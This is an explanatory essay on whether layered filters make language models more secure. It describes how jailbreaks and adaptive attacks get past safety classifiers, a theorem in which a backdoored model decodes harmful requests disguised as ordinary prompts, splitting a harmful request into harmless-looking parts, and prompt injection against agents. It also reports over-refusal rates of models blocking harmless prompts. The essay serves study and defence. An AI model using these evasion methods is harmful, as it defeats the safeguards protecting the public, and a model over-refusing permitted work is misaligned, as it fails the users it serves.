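# The filter paradox: whether adding rules and filters makes an AI model more or less secure

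## How filters and rules work, and what "more secure" means

A large language model is a program, trained on vast amounts of text, that answers written requests with text. Some of what these models can write would help a person build a weapon or break into a computer network, so the companies that run them add safeguards. Many of these safeguards are *rules*, which state in writing what the model may or may not do. A company puts them in the model's training material or in its standing instructions. Other safeguards are *filters*, which are components outside the model's own training that inspect requests or answers and can block, reroute or alter them.

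Specialists disagree about how much protection each new rule or filter adds. Some argue that a filter is a fixed pattern that attackers learn to get round, so adding more filters gains little and can even do harm. This idea is called the "filter paradox", though the name has no settled source. Others favour *defence in depth*, which combines several imperfect safeguards so that an attack must pass all of them. Filters have a practical advantage whichever view is right. When a company learns of a new trick, it can screen out the offending prompts before they reach the model instead of fully retraining it, as Quanta Magazine explained in December 2025.

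### The path of a request

A user might ask a chatbot which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The question is sensible, but it shares most of its words with a request for a poison-gas recipe, so it is a fair test of a safeguard.

The company's software combines the question with the system prompt, which contains the service's standing instructions. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Leaderboard* that models treat the system prompt as more trustworthy than what the user types. A homework service for children might include a rule in the system prompt to avoid hazardous chemistry.

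An input filter checks the user's question before it reaches the model. It is usually a *safety classifier*, a trained model that scores text as allowed or harmful. Lecture notes from MIT describe the usual industrial setup as a model placed between an input filter and an output filter, each of them a smaller model. Developers train a classifier on many harmful and harmless examples, as the course provider BlueDot explains, and this training data can be based on written rules. Anthropic, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), describes basing the training data for its biology classifier on a "constitution", a collection of rules that separate allowed from blocked content. An input filter can assess only the user's wording, because the model has not yet answered.

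If the question passes, the model receives it along with the standing instructions and the conversation so far. The developer has already trained the model to decline dangerous requests, which adds a separate layer of protection whose strength varies between models. On a set of tests that OpenAI built from cyber jailbreaks (prompts worded to get a model past its safeguards), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. While the model computes its answer, a *probe* may also be running, which is a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers passing through its network) instead of its text. OpenAI added probes to GPT-5.6 to detect cyber abuse.

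The output filter checks the model's answer. It can catch requests that the input filter misses, because a disguised request can still produce an answer that is plainly a recipe. When either filter is triggered, the user gets a refusal or a *fallback*, in which the system sends the request to a less capable model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5.

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole arrangement as one expression, in which P is the user's prompt:

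Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

The inner filter acts first, returning the prompt P unchanged if it scores P as safe, and otherwise returning nothing or a stock reply. The model turns what it receives into an answer, and the outer filter treats that answer the same way. An attack succeeds only if the inner filter passes P, the outer filter passes LLM(P), and the final text serves the harmful goal. That last condition is easy to forget. Xin and colleagues found that some of the more advanced attacks evaded detection, but that doing so made their results worse overall.

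The formula leaves out what happens after the model answers. OpenAI lists "offline detection and threat disruption" among its layers, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) mentions safeguards that detect and ban malicious users. Account reviewers can look across many conversations, so they may find a pattern in forty questions that each seem innocent. Their review comes too late to withdraw an answer, but it can prevent the next one, and OpenAI treats accounts more conservatively when it assesses them as higher risk.

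These stages are hard to tell apart from outside. *RefusalBench*, a comparison of 19 models on biology research prompts in May 2026, found that a model's provider predicted refusals. It attributed Anthropic's high rate more to the access path around the model than to the model's weights, since 99.8% of those refusals carried the same safety-policy code. Published rankings of "models" often combine the effects of the weights and the access path. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), for example, bases its safety index on tests of proprietary models through their developers' services, filters included, and of downloadable models run locally without safety classifiers.

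### Misses, false positives and the threshold

A safety classifier typically returns a score, for example between 0 and 1, and the company chooses the threshold above which the system blocks a request or answer. A *miss*, or false negative, is a harmful request or answer that the filter lets through. A *false positive* is a harmless one that it blocks. For a given classifier, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives.

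Take a service that receives 100 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones in a day. The figures are invented for illustration.

| System blocks scores above | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 500 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3,000 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 15,000 | 0.7% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 stops 15 more harmful requests but blocks 2,500 more harmless ones, or about 170 for each additional harmful request stopped. Lowering it further to 0.2 blocks 3,000 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one stopped. Because harmful requests are rare, most of what the filter blocks is harmless even at the loosest setting.

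*RefusalBench* combines the two errors using Youden's J, which is the share of dangerous requests refused minus the share of harmless requests refused. The three settings above have J values of roughly 0.80, 0.92 and 0.84, so the middle setting scores best. A company worried about biological weapons might still pick the strictest, since J gives a percentage point of missed weapons requests the same weight as a percentage point of blocked homework questions.

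The trade-off applies within a single classifier, and a better classifier makes fewer errors of both kinds. Nine of the models in *RefusalBench* refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts, but they refused anywhere from 3% (Grok 4.20) to 91% (Kimi K2.6) of harmless ones. A count of attacks blocked therefore means little without a count of harmless prompts blocked. As Artificial Analysis points out, a model that refused everything would get the highest score if only blocked attacks counted. To measure both, Xin and colleagues paired each of their 417 harmful prompts with a harmless one on the same topic.

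Some companies deliberately accept extra false positives. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic uses the term *safety margin* for the band of probably harmless requests that it sets a classifier to block. With this margin, an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier is still making requests that are unlikely to do harm.

All these rates apply only while harmful requests resemble the ones the company measured. An attacker can reword a request until its score drops, and then the measured rate of 5 misses in 100 no longer holds.

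### Attackers and testers

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get into the safety margin or slightly beyond it, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour. Developers worry most about a *universal jailbreak*, a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Timm and colleagues count an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

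*Red-teaming* means authorised attempts to break a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff together spent thousands of hours red-teaming Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak.

The value of such a result depends on how the testers attacked the defence. A fixed test replays a list of known attacks, while an *adaptive attacker* knows or learns the defence and changes the attack to fit it. The two methods can give very different results. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built a layered defence that stopped every conventional attack on a set of catastrophic-risk questions, then got past it 71% of the time with an attack designed for layered defences.

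### Four measures of security

The most common measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that get past every safeguard and receive a harmful answer. Many researchers, however, have computed this rate on a model alone, which leaves out the effect of any filters around it. Xin and colleagues found that one attack succeeded on 99% of harmful requests against Mistral-7B, a small downloadable model, when it had no filters. On average across the filters they tested, about 4% of the attack's prompts and answers escaped detection.

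A low success rate per attempt can also mislead, since attackers try again. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets chemical-weapons help from a model. In November 2026 that chance was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in fifty would be about 95% for Neon and about 50% for Astra. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from failures, which raises the odds, and companies close suspicious accounts, which lowers them.

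The hours experts need to break a system capture some of that persistence. UK AISI timed its own specialists as they looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They broke the earlier system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The later one took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. Because the specialists broke both systems, recording only whether each was broken would have hidden a roughly fortyfold difference in time. However, this measure depends on who the specialists are, and it becomes less meaningful as software takes over the search.

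An attacker with money can automate the search for jailbreaks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, built a toolkit that randomly recombines known jailbreak techniques, and estimated how much an attacker using it would spend to find one universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm et al., 2026) puts the cost in July 2026 at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, for which the report gives a lower bound of about $14,000.

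These prices are for an unskilled attacker. Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 385 of the 500 that experts assembled. Timm and colleagues also left out every method that adapts to the target's responses, so the $14,000 figure is weak evidence about an adaptive attacker.

The remaining measure is the severity of what a jailbreak unlocks. Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks in July 2026, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each step several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four things:

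- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

They add up the scores and may then raise the resulting level, but not lower it. If the jailbreak offers nothing beyond existing tools, the scoring stops at CJS-0. In Anthropic's example, someone jailbreaks a model into finding Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Severity in this sense can therefore fall without any change to the safeguards. The idea has spread beyond one company. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed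 a rating like the one security teams use for ordinary software flaws.

One of the four measures can improve while another barely changes. A new filter that recognises a thousand circulating jailbreaks will lower the attack success rate on a fixed test, but it may add only minutes to the time an expert needs to write a new jailbreak. Much of the disagreement over filters comes from people using different measures.

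### Three strengths of the claim

The sceptical view of filters comes in three strengths, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the next.

The weak claim is that every filter can be bypassed. Few people in the field deny it. Anthropic writes that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and UK AISI reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But the claim is equally true whether a system takes ten minutes or a month to break, so it doesn't distinguish systems by how much effort a bypass takes.

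The middle claim is that each further filter adds little against an attacker who adapts. To test it, researchers would have to run such an attacker against the same system with and without the extra filter, and compare how long the attacks took, how much they cost or how often they succeeded. UK AISI's two timings point against the claim, and the institute credits the progress in safeguards partly to additional layers. But the timings cannot settle the question, because the two systems differed in more than their filters.

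The strong claim, and the only one that deserves the word "paradox", is that adding a filter can make a system less secure. This is true only if, when a company turns the filter on and changes nothing else, the attack success rate rises, an attack takes fewer hours or dollars, or attackers achieve something more severe. A filter might cause this by giving attackers information they lacked or by being a weak point itself. A filter that blocks thousands of innocent questions and stops no attacker is a bad filter, but that alone doesn't make the system less secure.

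## The case that every filter can be learned and passed

Filters protected computer networks and email inboxes long before developers added them to language models, and attackers have a record of getting past them. People who distrust AI filters mainly cite that record. Since 2025 they have also had a mathematical argument from cryptographers, which holds for some models no matter how well developers train the filter.

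### Enumerating badness

In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), firewall developer Marcus Ranum complained that most security tools worked by "enumerating badness", which meant blocking a list of known threats. He thought the habit dated from a time when there were only about 15 well-known ways to break into a network. By 2005 a typical antivirus program recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and some industry analysts counted 200 to 700 new threats a month. Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer, and he argued that it would be far easier to list those and let nothing else run.

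Ranum complained about the length of the list, but also that it can contain only attacks somebody has already seen, so it doesn't protect the first victims of a new one. He treated regular updates as a symptom of the problem, because a product that needs them commits its owner to an arms race in which the attacker moves first.

Ranum's remedy was "default deny", which means blocking everything except what the owner has approved. An electronic banking client wanted to use the equipment in front of its website to divert known attacks. Ranum persuaded the client to list every correctly formed web address for the site instead, and to divert all other traffic to a locked-down server. He reported that the site had held up well.

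This remedy barely transfers to a chatbot. A bank can list its own web addresses, but no company can list all the harmless things people might ask a general-purpose assistant, and customers pay for such an assistant partly because it handles requests nobody foresaw. Executives had raised a similar objection with Ranum, saying their networks were too complicated to list. He replied that a chief technology officer ought to know what the technology is doing, which is reasonable for a company network but not for human language. A service with a single job, such as tracking parcels, could come closer to default deny.

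Ranum's diagnosis applies to AI models better than his remedy does, but it needs a correction. Unlike a list, a safety classifier learns from examples, so it can block a new attack that resembles an old one.

Ranum was just as scornful of "penetrate and patch", the repeated cycle in which testers find a hole and developers fix it. If it worked, he wrote, Internet Explorer would have had no security bugs left after ten years of two or three a month. A sceptic could say the same of red-teaming AI filters, but a count of bugs doesn't measure how hard each one was to find. UK AISI's specialists needed far longer to break the later of the two systems they timed.

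### Spam filters

Researchers first measured what happens to a trained filter under attack by studying spam. Many email filters of the early 2000s used a method called naive Bayes. The filter learns from sorted mail how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate messages, then adds up the evidence from all the words in a new message:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum, over all words, of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

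Here P(word | spam) is the probability that a spam message contains the word. A word common in spam raises the score, a word common in ordinary letters lowers it, and the filter blocks any message that scores above a threshold. Because the score is a sum, a spammer who can't remove the sales pitch can add words common in ordinary letters until the total drops below the threshold.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer, who alters a message only when the gain from getting it through exceeds the loss from changing it. In the simplest experiment, the spammer knew everything about the filter, gained 20 units for each delivered message and lost one for each added word, and so could add up to 20 words. The test collection held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list.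 The filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the attack and all 481 under attack. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the filter missed 408.

Dalvi and colleagues then adapted the filter to the attack. For each incoming message, the new version estimated how likely it was that a spammer had produced it by altering a more blatant one. In the word-adding game it missed 93 spam messages, one fewer than the old filter had missed with nobody attacking it. It also blocked no legitimate messages, while the old filter had blocked two. The results improved because spammers now rarely sent anything unaltered, so a suspicious-looking message with no sign of alteration was more likely to be genuine. The new filter recovered only partially against synonyms, missing 164 messages.

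These figures overstate the success of whichever side moved last, because each side knew the other's costs and strategy. Dalvi and colleagues therefore also ran the game for many rounds, and it never settled. Once spammers had used a set of innocent words, the retrained filter stopped counting those words as innocent. Spammers switched to other words, the first set gradually looked innocent again, and the filter's performance swung between two levels. The filter that anticipated the attack still did much better in every round than the one that ignored it.

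Real spammers don't have a copy of the filter. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied how an attacker could work out a filter's rules by probing it. A later section covers the use of this method against AI systems. In a companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), they measured how much such knowledge helps a spammer. They trained two filters on up to 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but sets them to separate spam from legitimate mail as accurately as possible. With both filters blocking 10% of legitimate mail, Lowd and Meek calculated how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

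| How the spammer picks words | Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | none | never works | never works |
| Common in ordinary English | none | 898 or more | 845 or more |
| Common in ordinary English, rare in spam | none | 112 at best | 149 at best |
| First useful words found by testing | about 3,100 and 4,300 | 59 | 20 |
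| Best words found by testing | about 62,000 and 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

Adding random words backfired because so many spammers already padded their messages with them that a random word had become a sign of spam. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) cited the failure of random and common words as evidence that attacks without feedback don't work on naive Bayes. The attack in the third row of the table is the exception, since a spammer who compared public collections of spam and ordinary English could do fairly well without sending any test messages.

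The maximum entropy filter was the better of the two on ordinary mail, with 31% fewer misses. But it was easier to pass in an attack with test messages, because it put a great deal of weight on a few words, and a spammer who found them needed little else. A filter's accuracy on ordinary mail was therefore a poor guide to its resistance to attack. McKenzie and colleagues found a comparable gap in their layered AI defence twenty years later.

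Lowd and Meek also considered whether the testing would be worth the effort. Even if anyone could find a bypass, only a few people might gain enough from it to bother. Someone who wants to deliver ten million messages can reasonably send 100,000 test messages, but if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts, even 10,000 may be too many.

Lowd and Meek also looked for a defence. Adding random errors to the filter's decisions failed, because an attacker can repeat each test and average the errors out. Frequent retraining worked. In this experiment, the spammer could add up to 100 words to a message from a list of 1,000 good words. The attack cut the amount of blocked spam by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek then retrained both filters on 5,000 recent messages that included the doctored spam. After that, each filter blocked about as much spam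 as before the attack, and in most cases slightly more.

The experiment ended before the spammer could search for new words. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that defenders can retrain faster than spammers can search. Their results are good evidence that a filter becomes less effective if it isn't retrained, but they give little reason to think filtering is futile, since one round of retraining undid an attack that had defeated almost the entire filter. A jailbreaker also has a harder job than a spammer in one respect. A spam message with fifty stray words at the bottom still advertises the product, but a request disguised heavily enough to pass a filter may no longer get a useful answer from the model, as Xin and colleagues found with some advanced attacks.

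### The impossibility theorem

Retraining has been successful, but for some models no amount of it will permanently close the gap if the filter does much less computing than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved this in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, which ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted for 2026.

Their main theorem concerns input filters. It starts with any source of innocent prompts, such as the ordinary users of a chatbot, and requires only that these prompts are varied enough. For every such source there exist an adversarial source of prompts and a language model with these properties:

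- the adversarial prompts cause the model to produce harmful output
- the model answers almost all innocent prompts exactly as an ordinary model would
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones

The filter must also let innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could succeed by blocking everything.

The argument requires the filter to be weaker than the model. Companies build filters this way in practice, and Ball and colleagues argue that they have little choice. If a filter were as capable as the model and its owner trusted it, the owner could use the filter in place of the model. If the owner didn't trust it, somebody would have to check the filter, just as the filter was meant to check the model.

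The proof relies on *time-lock puzzles*, which Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle hides a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and picks a random number r. To open the puzzle, a solver must square r, square the result, and so on t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The answer is

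r^(2^t) mod n

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't help, and cryptographers know of no shortcut for a solver who lacks p and q. The maker, who knows both, can take a shortcut by replacing the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For a small example, let p = 7 and q = 11, so n = 77, and let r = 2 and t = 10. The solver squares ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker computes (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, finds that 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and gets the same answer from 2^4 = 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a very large t, the maker still finishes almost immediately, while the solver has to work through every step.

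In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's answer as the key, and sets t so that the model has time to finish the squarings but the filter does not. The encrypted message looks like a string of random digits, which would be suspicious, so the attacker disguises it as an ordinary prompt. Software that generates text uses random numbers to choose among likely words. The attacker replaces those numbers with the encrypted message, and the software produces an ordinary-looking prompt. Ball and colleagues' specially built model recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle and follows the hidden request. A fast filter cannot distinguish the disguised prompts from innocent ones, so any rule it applied would block both equally often.

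All this assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. Ball and colleagues also prove two variants that rest on weaker assumptions and defeat stronger filters, including ones more powerful than the model. In the first, the attacker and the model share a secret key, and the proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. In the second, the model has a public key, and the proof needs public-key encryption. In both variants, the model must actively cooperate with the attacker.

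Output filters have the advantage of reading the answer as well as the question, so the theorem about them is narrower. For any model, there exist a second model and a definition of harm such that the second model's outputs are harmful by that definition, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore matters only when harm is hard to recognise, which excludes a poison-gas recipe in plain words. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client.

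Ball and colleagues find a related limit on filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. Their argument draws on watermarking, the practice of hiding a detectable mark in generated text. If a watermark can survive a given kind of editing, an attacker can hide a harmful instruction that survives a filter limited to the same kind of editing. Ball and colleagues conclude from all these results that external filters alone cannot make a model safe, and that judgement has to come from the model itself.

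In *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) got harmful requests past the input filters of four commercial chatbots, where the filters had less computing power than the models behind them. The attack illustrates the theorem in practice, although the method has no formal connection to the theorem's construction.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) use probability to reach a similar conclusion in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. Safety training usually makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible. It multiplies the original probability P(y) of each answer y by a positive weight w(y), then rescales the results to add up to one, so any probability that was above zero stays above zero. Dutt and colleagues added filters on top of this training, including some that draw several candidate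 answers and return the least risky, and gradually increased the filters' budgets. The rate of harmful output fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter they tried.

The levelling-off is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dutt and colleagues identified harmful answers by keywords, and this method can count a refusal that repeats the user's words as a harmful answer. Some of the remaining harm may therefore be measurement error. The probability argument is sound, but a probability above zero can still be so small that no attacker would ever see the harmful answer.

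### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

The filter in Ball and colleagues' theorem lacks computing power, but a filter can also lack information that more computing power wouldn't supply. David Glukhov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a knowledgeable attacker can reconstruct a forbidden answer from a collection of permitted ones. A filter that scores each message separately is right to pass them all, because each is harmless and the attacker combines them elsewhere.

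Better training can't fix this, because no single message contains anything that would justify blocking it. A lower threshold would stop the attacker, but it would also stop the students and engineers who ask the same questions for ordinary reasons. Dutt and colleagues describe a version that is easier to detect, in which all the parts belong to one conversation and only the full sequence looks suspicious. A filter that scores the whole conversation might detect the attack, and so might account reviewers, unless the attacker spreads the questions over several accounts or companies.

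To use this method, an attacker has to know which parts are needed and how they fit together, and in dangerous fields that knowledge is much of the scarce expertise. A novice who asked the model how to divide the task would have to describe the goal, which the filter could catch. The blind spot is real, but the people best able to exploit it are those who need the least help, so many such cases might rank low on Anthropic's draft severity scale.

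### What the theorems leave open

*Lecture 18* (Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes from an MIT class taught by a co-author of the theorem, describes the result as ruling out filters against an attacker and a model that work together, but not against attacks on a fixed model that its developer trained honestly. The theorem starts with an honest model and constructs a malicious replacement that has the extra machinery to recover and open hidden puzzles. It does not establish that a model already on the market can be jailbroken. Quanta Magazine made a broader claim, writing that the results should hold for any filter-based system and for any future technology.

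Ball and colleagues concede that their model may look contrived, but they warn that contrived weaknesses tend to become real. They cite the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016 through a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. The warning is fair, but one example chosen after the event doesn't show how many theoretical weaknesses matter in practice. The theorem applies most directly to a buyer who doesn't trust a supplier's model and hopes to make it safe by adding filters. If someone has built a hidden channel into that model, a fast input filter may never detect it. The theorem applies less directly to a company that filters its own model and has no reason to suspect sabotage.

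"Much faster" here means that if the model takes t steps to produce each piece of text, the filter takes far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is some fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take well under a million. A filter with 1% of the model's computing budget would have ten billion steps, so the theorem as proved would not cover it. Time-lock puzzles may be harder to speed up than the proof requires, in which case a stronger version of the theorem could cover such filters too.

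The theorem also doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model. Gluch and colleagues add that attackers might still fool such a filter with inputs designed for it. A company could try to save money by using its powerful filter only on requests that a fast filter flags, but a perfectly disguised prompt would never reach the powerful one.

The input theorem and the output theorem also cover different situations, so a company can benefit from using both kinds of filter. To get past both, an attacker must disguise the question, and the answer must either be hard to recognise as harmful or be disguised by the model in a form the attacker can read. Ball and colleagues' specially built models could presumably disguise their answers this way, but whether an honestly trained model would do so reliably has to be tested experimentally.

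These results concern filters that sit outside the model and process only text. They do not cover methods that read the model's internal activations, such as probes, which the next section discusses. In the construction behind the input theorem, the model has to decode the hidden request before it can act on it, so the decoded request exists somewhere inside the model even though it never appears in the prompt.

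The theorems therefore support the weak claim that a bypass can exist for any filter of the usual kind. They have little bearing on the middle claim, because proving that a bypass exists doesn't show how hard it is to find. Timm and colleagues' automated attacks broke some commercial models with little effort and failed against others. A bypass may exist for every one of these systems, but how hard it is to find still matters to anyone choosing which to deploy.

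The theorems don't support the strong claim, that adding a filter can make a system less secure, and a short argument points the other way. A filter that can only pass or block may stop some of the prompts that would get a harmful answer from the unfiltered model, but it can't add new ones, so the filtered system has at most as many successful attacks. Anyone who defends the strong claim has to show that the filter does something besides blocking, for example that attackers learn from its refusals or that the filter is itself open to attack. Whether this happens depends on the particular system, and cryptography alone can't settle it.

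### Limiting what a bypass achieves

If attackers will sometimes get through, designers can still reduce what those attackers gain. Ranum already favoured this approach. He admired programs such as Postfix and Qmail, two mail servers whose designers had divided them into compartments with separate permissions. An intruder who takes over one compartment gets only that compartment's permissions.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, applied the idea to AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending email or moving files. Agents often read text from strangers, and an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or a message in the hope that the agent obeys them. This is known as prompt injection. A filter is meant to recognise the planted instructions, while the paper's system, CaMeL, is designed on the assumption that some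 will get through. It works out the sequence of actions from the user's request, and text that the agent reads later cannot change that sequence. It also tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts where it may go. A planted instruction might still lead the model to misread an email, but it can't add a step that sends the user's files to a stranger.

Such a design gives up some flexibility, because many useful tasks depend on deciding what to do next based on what the agent has just read. It also protects a user against third parties, so it does little when the user is the attacker. Someone who asks a chatbot for a weapon recipe needs nothing more from the system once the recipe is on the screen. The nearest equivalent for that case is a model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. Dutt and colleagues suggest that closing the remaining gap may require methods that change what a model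 can represent. Quanta Magazine lists retraining on carefully selected data as one option, but describes it as difficult because modern models learn from nearly the whole internet.

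## The case that layered filters protect

People who favour layered filters mostly concede that a skilled attacker can get past any of them. But they argue that each layer should make a working attack slower to find, more expensive or less useful, so that fewer people manage one and the company has longer to notice those who do. Developers and outside testers have measured these effects, which have grown considerably for the best-defended systems.

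### The Swiss cheese model

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied the comparison to AI in *Constitutional Classifiers*, arguing that several classifiers can together protect a model even if none is perfectly robust alone. Timm and colleagues prefer to compare AI safeguards to aircraft, which engineers design to land safely after losing an engine.

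Suppose the model's own training, an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of harmful requests. If the misses are unrelated, all three layers miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the requests, or one in 1,000. If all three miss the same requests, one in ten still gets through. Real systems fall somewhere in between, and a separate section discusses where. Developers try to keep the misses unrelated. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason.

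OpenAI makes a similar argument about the steps of an attack. A serious cyberattack takes a model dozens to hundreds of turns, and if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the attacker's work multiplies. An attacker with a 90% chance of getting through on each turn would get through fifty in a row only about 0.5% of the time. Attackers can retry failed turns, so their real odds are better. A universal jailbreak removes the obstacle almost entirely because the same method works on every turn, so developers concentrate on finding universal jailbreaks first.

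### Why blocking alone can't help an attacker

The argument that a blocking filter can't create new successful attacks is more general than it may look. Let A be the set of prompts that would get a harmful answer from a system as it stands, and let F be the set of prompts that get through a new filter. Once the company adds the filter, the successful prompts are those in both sets:

A ∩ F ⊆ A

If 40 prompts out of a million would have worked before, the filter may leave 40, 12 or none, but it can't leave 41.

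Models generate text partly at random, so a prompt can fail once and work the next time. The conclusion still holds, because an extra chance of being blocked can only lower each prompt's odds of working. It also holds if the attacker knows the filter perfectly. The filter only shortens the list of working prompts, so the easiest one left takes at least as much effort as the easiest one before.

This rule holds even when a filter is faulty. During Anthropic's first large test of its classifiers, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the company traced it to this error. Without the classifier, the participant would have received the whole answer.

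The argument doesn't show that a filter helps, because it also holds for a filter that never blocks anything. It also applies only to filters that block prompts, not to those that send them to a fallback model. The fallback model might have weaker refusal training and answer a prompt that the first model would have refused, though with less skill.

The strong claim therefore depends on what else a filter changes. There are four possibilities:

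- It could leak information. Refusals may show an attacker which wordings are close to working, so that the attacker finds one of the remaining jailbreaks sooner.
- It could open a new way in, because a filter is itself software that people can attack.
- It could block defenders, such as engineers trying to fix the flaws that attackers want to exploit. The model gives attackers no more help than before, but their targets are worse protected.
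- It could change the model or the people who run it. A company that trusts its filters might put less effort into refusal training, or release a more dangerous model.

The last possibility is hard to test because companies rarely keep a model fixed while they add filters. OpenAI tested its models' biology refusals without the surrounding filters. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided unsafe answers on 94.3% of the most severe prompts, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. It also refused about 1% of harmless prompts, compared with 8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI doesn't attribute the change to its filters, and a company could reasonably accept that tradeoff with or without them. But because the model inside the filters changed between releases, comparing two releases can't isolate the effect of the filters.

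### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published more detail about its filters than most developers have. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers, after the written constitution of rules used to train them. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining the properties of household chemicals but forbid content about acquiring restricted ones.

To turn these rules into a filter, developers have a model without refusal training write questions in every category, then harmless and harmful answers to them. Software creates more examples by translating them, rewording them and combining them with known jailbreak techniques. Another model invents new attacks. The developers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text to teach the classifiers what not to flag, then train two language models on the whole collection, one to check inputs and one to check outputs.

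This method partly addresses Ranum's complaint about enumerating badness. The constitution lists dangerous subjects, which change slowly, and the software generates many disguises for them. If a new threat appears, the company can edit the rules and generate new training data before anyone has collected real attacks. The training still depends on the disguises that the developers think of and their models generate, so a new kind may get through.

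The output classifier has to work while the model is still writing, because users expect to see an answer as it appears. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Sharma and colleagues trained it to minimise this quantity:

λ × L(next word) + the sum, over all positions t, of L(y, p_t)

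Here y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_t is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. The first term preserves the classifier's ability to predict ordinary text, and λ sets that term's weight. The second term penalises wrong estimates at every position, which trains the classifier to recognise a harmful answer early.

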